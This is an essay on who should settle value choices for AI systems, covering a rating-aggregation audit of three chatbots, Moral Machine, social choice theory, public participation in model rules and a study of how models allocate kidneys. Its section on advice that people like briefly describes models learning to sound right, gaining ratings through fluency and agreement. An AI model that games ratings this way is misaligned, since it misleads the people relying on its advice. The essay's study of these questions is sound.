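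Du, an independent researcher, gave three language models 2,000 sets of ratings. Half of the sets contained random numbers, and the other half contained real people's ratings of films. Each model saw every set three times, each time with a different version of the request, which produced 18,000 responses. In the first version, the user didn't say how to combine the ratings. In the second, the user told the model not to decide this itself and to ask first if it mattered. In the third, the user told the model to choose a reasonable method and explain it briefly. The results below cover only the 1,200 sets in which the two rules led to different recommendations.

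| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended a single option** | | | |
| Request did not mention the method | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| User kept the choice of method | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| User left the choice to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the highest total, method not mentioned** | | | |
| Random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
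| **Picked the highest total, choice left to the model** | | | |
| Random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost always showed which option would rank highest under each method and prompted users to choose a method. When both people had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases under the same instruction, so they were not simply refusing to answer.

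Without that instruction, the models nearly always settled the question themselves, and in different ways. Given the same film ratings from two friends, Qwen usually recommended the option with the highest total, while Claude usually recommended the one that protects the less satisfied friend. All three models picked the right option every time Du told them which rule to apply, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. The models didn't follow fixed rules of their own either. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

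The audit covered only two people and five options in a single exchange, and the people who rated the films were not trying to choose one together. Real friends would say "I had Thai yesterday" instead of giving numbers, and they could argue with the first suggestion. Another model classified most of the responses, though human checks of 270 of them matched its classifications at least 98.5% of the time.

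The models' behaviour suggests having them ask about the method whenever it affects the result, but in Du's test the question goes only to the user, because her friend isn't in the conversation. With the ratings in the table, the user would get 4 from option D and only 1 from option C, while her friend would get 9 from option C. The user therefore has a reason to say that the fair method is the one that protects whoever does worse.

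## Whose judgement should govern an AI system

The chatbot's developer could make this decision instead of the user by choosing one method for everybody in advance. Her friend would then no longer depend on what she finds fair, but the developer would have to decide whose judgement to build in. It could follow experts and the principles they write, combine the views of the public, or adopt whatever a fair procedure produces. It could also leave the question to the system, hoping that a sufficiently intelligent machine would judge better than people.

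### A floor that preferences cannot lower

One argument for principles is that people's ratings can badly mislead a system. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should stop aiming at aggregated human preferences. People say they want honest and accurate answers, but when rating answers one at a time, they reward agreement more consistently than correction. Raters who lack the expertise to judge a legal or medical answer go by its fluency, confidence and length, so a system that learns from their ratings learns to sound right.

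Kazeev and Phan would hold every AI system to four minimum standards: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence means success at solving the user's actual problem, and the other three standards limit how the system may do so. A medical assistant might get a patient to take her pills, and so help her recover, by exaggerating how well they work. Kazeev and Phan would still forbid the lie, though a utilitarian might allow it. Beyond these standards, they want systems to adapt to local customs and to set out the range of reasonable views when people disagree about matters such as economic growth and conservation.

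Researchers can check much of this minimum standard without asking whether anyone approves of the answers. They can compare a model's forecasts with what happens, and see whether the businesses it advises survive. McGrath thought people had no such check for moral experts.

Majorities can also hold views that no company would want to spread. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that reproduced local opinion would endorse hitting children wherever most people think it is right.

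Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor lacks democratic legitimacy. They reply that a majority can adopt a bad norm by a legitimate process, and that training on ratings isn't very democratic either, because it follows the preferences of whichever raters the company could afford. Both replies seem right, but Estlund's question about what makes a correct person the boss also applies to the people who write the floor. Kazeev and Phan partly answer it by asking developers to publish the floor with their reasons and let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

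The floor is least useful for evaluative disagreements about welfare. It would require the council's AI adviser to report the water survey truthfully, but the adviser could recommend either the clinic or the pipes and still be accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan accept this. They treat the choice of a disputed goal as a legitimate value tradeoff, so somebody else has to make that choice.

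Their four standards may not be enough even for questions about physically punishing children. Parents can lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a parent in one of them who asks how to make a child obey could get an accurate and lawful answer that harms the child. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on answers that are lawful but harmful. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and whether the child's welfare matters as much as the parent's. A utilitarian would say it does, but no forecast could test that view.

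Principles also need interpreting. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that principles conflict, or favour neither answer, in a substantial portion of the comparisons people label for training. If a dying man asks about his chances, honesty and kindness may favour different answers. A rater, an engineer or the trained model then has to choose between them.

### What forty million answers could not settle

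A company that distrusts its own list of principles could ask the public. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the largest attempt so far, a website called Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the site had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

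Most respondents preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones. A carmaker could therefore program all its cars to follow the worldwide average or program them differently for each country, and its choice would affect whether some older people survived.

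The survey was not a good basis for policy. Its respondents were volunteers who had found the website, and young men were heavily over-represented. Respondents also tended to save people of higher social status, such as executives, over homeless people. A welfare standard would justify this choice only if the executive's survival would do more good. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already opposed choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. Another forty million answers would have measured the respondents' preferences more precisely, but would not have shown that a car should act on them.

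Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out three choices that designers must make before any system can follow the public's views: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those people think (*measurement*), and how to combine the results (*aggregation*). (Seth Baum is not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik.)

Baum illustrates standing with a more ordinary decision about self-driving cars. Driving faster saves the passengers time but uses more energy, and one study found a 13% difference in energy efficiency per mile between ways of programming the car. If the faster setting benefits the passengers by 1 unit of welfare but reduces everybody else's welfare, including that of people not yet born, by a total of 3 units, a car that learns only from its passengers will still always drive fast. Elections usually exclude people under 15, who make up about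 a quarter of everyone alive. Robots that learn from farm managers how to treat livestock will give the animals no say.

How a system measures people's values can matter just as much. An environmentalist may think people should drive slowly but drive fast herself, so a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that follows her stated view won't. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found yearly rates from −6% to infinity. The $1 million of damage a century from now in the earlier example is worth about $487 million today at −6% and nothing at an infinite rate.

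The aggregation rule has to deal with views that people refuse to trade off, like those of the survey respondents for whom no number of cash transfers was enough. It may one day also have to deal with voters that can be copied. If AI systems had standing and every copy had a vote, somebody could win any election by copying a program enough times.

Designers have to answer these questions themselves, because the system needs the answers before it can consult anyone. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States. American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them, so the result depended on who already had a vote.

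Baum also examines the claim that a large crowd judges better than a few designers. "Better" needs a standard, and taking it from the crowd's own views would be circular. If the standard is welfare, polling the public is only a way to find out what produces the most welfare, and a utilitarian should drop it where it works badly. Baum concludes that whether to count animals or future people can matter more than whether to consult the public.

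Vincent Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), they argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Developers who train reward models on many people's comparisons already combine those comparisons, often by a rule nobody chose, so choosing one deliberately would be an improvement. A developer can use the theory to work out, for instance, whether adding several near-copies of one answer would change the winner under a given rule, but not whether a cow's welfare should count, which is Baum's point about standing.

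### Who can overrule the public

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true principles. Gabriel thinks a procedure can be fair even if nobody can show that its results are true.

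Gabriel, working with Geoff Keeling of Google, argues that developers should align AI systems with principles that come from fair processes. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) criticises the view that AI systems should follow human intentions. According to PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling*, the same argument also applies to the aim of making them helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both approaches are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that both neglect the need to justify a system's conduct to everyone it affects.

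The restaurant example shows that the older views leave out fairness to people other than the user. A chatbot could do exactly what the user intends, help her, tell her no lies and do little harm to anyone, and still treat her friend unfairly by letting her pick the rule. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, the friend has a claim to a rule that he too could accept as the product of a fair process.

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that current training methods can provide this. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI, and argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct or makes that answer politically legitimate. The research group MINT summarises their article in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025).

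Fair processes can also approve harmful rules. Kazeev and Phan warn that if the people negotiating a norm hold views that violate their floor, the procedure may endorse those views. A defender of fair procedures could exclude some results in advance, but somebody would have to choose which ones.

It also matters in practice whether a company has to obey the process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six levels of public power over a decision.

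| Level | What the public process does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Interprets the advice and decides |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect by default | Amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Writes a binding rule | Sets it aside only if it is infeasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically in agreed circumstances and binds the company | No longer chooses when to consult |
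| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | No longer controls the procedure |

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues describe the group as roughly representative of the US public. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the rules and used the result to train a research model. It later used one of the rules in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at level 1, because Anthropic had not committed beforehand to any method of accepting or rejecting the public's input.

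Anthropic also left out statements that divided the participants, including one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. That made the final list easier to accept, but it removed a question that utilitarians and their critics most need answered.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others, so this exercise was advisory too.

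Processes with more power are not always more representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, but its designers never meant it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only give advice. Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend level 5 for everything, because a company that binds itself to a poorly informed process may have to carry out a bad decision. A utilitarian would weigh that risk against Bentham's worry that people with a stake in the result will interpret advice to suit themselves.

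Even a large participatory project can leave the main choices to its organisers. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped to train an image generator to design public spaces. The participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The project then gathered 37,710 comparisons of images and used majority voting to turn them into pairs of better and worse designs for training. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but many comparisons were neutral.

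A resident may feel safe in a square because she knows the shopkeepers, and a picture can't show that. Mushkani proposes giving people like her *procedural standing*, so that they can challenge the categories and the voting rule as well as supply answers. That would give the public more control, though every right to challenge makes decisions slower and more expensive.

### Asking a wiser judge

A superior intelligence might avoid the mistakes that experts, majorities and procedures make. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He later imagined giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, so that it could work out one or more consistent general theories.

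A machine like that might find contradictions that no human philosopher has noticed. But the examples would include the moral mistakes of their time, and a consistent theory can still repeat them. If the machine produced two consistent theories that differed on whether achievement is part of welfare, somebody would have to choose between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and, in his words, "had grown up farther together". The system would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and his proposal would keep them from building in their own mistakes or those of their century.

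According to Baum, Yudkowsky suggested that under this proposal a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. For the minority to outweigh the majority, each of its members must care more than six times as much as each member of the majority. The system would therefore need to make the interpersonal comparisons that divided Robbins's officials, and Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that it could.

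Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the conclusion that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes Benatar didn't start out wishing for that. The designers would also have to choose how long the imagined people reflect and whether they do it alone or together, since groups can encourage kindness but also groupthink. Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal cannot guide anything until somebody has fully worked out what people would want. Until then, nobody could tell a correct report of humanity's improved wishes from a mistaken one.

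Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg (2021) make a much more modest proposal in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They begin with a transplant surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

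Their method would predict what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased:

1. Researchers ask the public and doctors which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. They tidy the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants.
3. They ask people to choose between patients when those features conflict, with the option of tossing a coin.
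4. A program learns to predict each person's choices from the features.
5. Researchers measure how ignorance, confusion and bias change people's choices, and correct the predictions accordingly.

For the last step, researchers could compare people who have more information with people who have less. For example, 65% of participants might prefer a patient who drinks lightly to one who drinks heavily but has more children, while only 40% do among those who learn that drinking did not cause the heavy drinker's illness. The program would predict that an informed group would choose the heavy drinker. This would correct for ignorance, but the remaining 60–40 split may reflect different values, which more information might not change.

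Correcting for bias requires deciding what counts as bias. Nearly all the participants in their early surveys agreed that race and wealth should not matter and that urgency and the chance of success should. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants. A program can either count dependants or ignore them as a source of bias, and either choice favours the judgement of one group of participants over the other's.

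Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't claim that the corrected judgement makes a choice right, and they admit that they have not tested all of their suggestions. They want the surgeon to keep making the decisions. If the program disagrees with him, he has a reason to think again, or to consult a committee if there is time. If it agrees, they say, he can be more confident. That depends on where his errors come from, because a program that learned from his choices may share any bias he has when rested and well informed. Its agreement would then be weak evidence that he is right, although a disagreement could still reveal that he is very tired.

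### Several models and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how models decide such cases without this kind of correction. They used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer ones have since replaced. The models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those people made in earlier studies.

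When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. The models and people disagreed more when the features conflicted. Most people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the patient who drank less often.

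DeepSeek would therefore give the kidney to a 30-year-old who drinks heavily rather than a 70-year-old who hardly drinks, and Llama would do the opposite. A hospital that wanted an AI to decide would have to choose which one. In cases designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected.

That doesn't show that the models were wrong. The people in the studies were no more authoritative than the visitors to Moral Machine, and they came mainly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. On a welfare standard, dependants matter because a parent's death harms them, but drinking matters only through its effects, such as a shorter life for the patient. The majority's answers don't show whether people weighed those effects correctly. The study is better evidence that the models disagree with one another, and that a hospital can learn little from agreement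 in easy cases about what a model will do in hard ones.

The models' answers also showed far less hesitation than people's. In the 14 basic choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority's, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% depending on the model. When the researchers added a coin-toss option, people chose it regularly, but most models almost never did. Replacing the coin toss with "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

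### Advice that people like

People may still prefer a model's moral advice. In a 2025 study, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans read advice about 50 dilemmas and rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

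This suggests that many people would find such advice acceptable. But the raters had no answer key, so their correctness ratings measured how correct the advice seemed to them. If Kazeev and Phan are right that people use fluency and confidence as signs of quality, a model can get high ratings by improving its prose.

High ratings are evidence of good advice only if good advice gets them more often than bad advice does. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time. One speaks plainly and gets a high rating for 60% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. The other is persuasive and gets a high rating for 90% of her right answers and 90% of her wrong ones.

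| | Plain adviser | Persuasive adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Answers with a high rating | 48% | 90% |
| Highly rated answers that are right | 88% | 70% |

The persuasive adviser gets much higher ratings than the plain one, although he is no more reliable. Her ratings help to distinguish her good answers from her bad ones, but his don't. A developer that trained the plain adviser to get higher ratings might end up with the persuasive one.

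A patient's later health can show that persuasive advice about a treatment was wrong, but there may be no such check on advice about values, as with McGrath's moral experts. The literature that Dickerson and colleagues review suggests that people often find a model's moral advice balanced or empathetic but remain reluctant to give a machine moral authority.

### The same judgement in a thousand hospitals

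A surgeon who misjudges a difficult kind of case harms her own patients, but a model used in a thousand hospitals can repeat the same mistake in all of them. Suppose one surgeon in each hospital faces the same kind of choice between patients. If each independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, about 600 will do so. If the hospitals instead use a single model that has a 60% chance of being right about this kind of case and applies the same view everywhere, the choice will be right in all thousand hospitals or in none.

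The average is 600 either way, so a utilitarian who looked only at expected welfare in these thousand cases would be indifferent. But when surgeons choose differently, they produce evidence about which choice works better, and hospitals can use it for the next thousand patients. When everyone follows the model, nobody sees how patients would have fared under the other choice. The losses also fall on the same kind of person each time, such as a 70-year-old who would have had some chance with most surgeons but has none if they all follow the model.

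*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from AI & Humanity, draws on Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. The speaker argues for adding randomness to automated decisions. If a kidney would give one patient 12 more years and another 8, a lottery might give them chances of 60% and 40%. The average gain would be 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 years per kidney, 1.6 fewer than if the first patient were always chosen. Most utilitarians would reject that lottery. But if nobody can tell which patient would gain more, a lottery gives both a chance without lowering the expected gain.

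A developer can also change an AI system's judgement, which no one can do to a thousand surgeons at once. Dickerson and colleagues further trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people. One of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of those people's other choices before the training and 77% after it. So a fairly small set of examples can alter which patients a model favours, and a hospital that trusts the system's judgement is also trusting whoever selects those examples.

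A company that discovers a mistake can correct it everywhere in days, whereas NICE took about ten years to replace its values for the EQ-5D-5L. But a bad change spreads just as fast, and the company may gain from it. Users may not notice, because each sees only a few answers. Outside examiners need to test the changed model's own answers. Razeghi argues that an audit using a fixed collection of responses can miss failures when the model's own responses have a different distribution.

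### Reporting disagreement and handing the decision back

The program could tell the surgeon how people disagree instead of naming a patient. It might report that 60 of 100 people in the hospital's survey would choose the younger patient, and that most of the others gave more weight to the older patient's children. She would then know which considerations divided people and that she was making a judgement about values, neither of which a recommendation alone would show her.

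A report like this suits disagreements about values rather than facts. If the survey's participants disagreed about whether a kidney matched a patient's blood type, the surgeon would need a laboratory result rather than a poll. The program therefore has to separate evaluative questions from factual ones, and developers will not always agree on how to classify a question.

An AI system also has to recognise hard cases, which the models in the kidney study did badly even after further training. They failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the responses where people had expressed it, and when they did express indecision, people had been decided more than 60% of the time. If people would hesitate over 200 of 1,000 choices, a program with those error rates would flag fewer than 50 of the 200. If it flagged 49 of them, it would also flag at least 74 choices that people found clear. A surgeon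 who relied on the flags would miss most of the difficult cases and waste time on easy ones.

Handing the decision back also takes time. If a committee would choose a patient who gains half a year more on average, but waiting for the committee would reduce the kidney's benefit by a year, the program should make a recommendation at once. The same delay might do no harm when the decision is about next year's budget.

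When an AI system hands a decision back to someone, that person must also be entitled to make it. The surgeon is, because the hospital has given her that job and she is not one of the patients. A woman who asks a chatbot how to divide her late father's belongings with her brother has a stake in which method is used, like the user choosing a restaurant with her friend. The chatbot could show her what she and her brother would each get if they split the belongings equally or gave more to whoever needs more, and suggest that they choose a method together.
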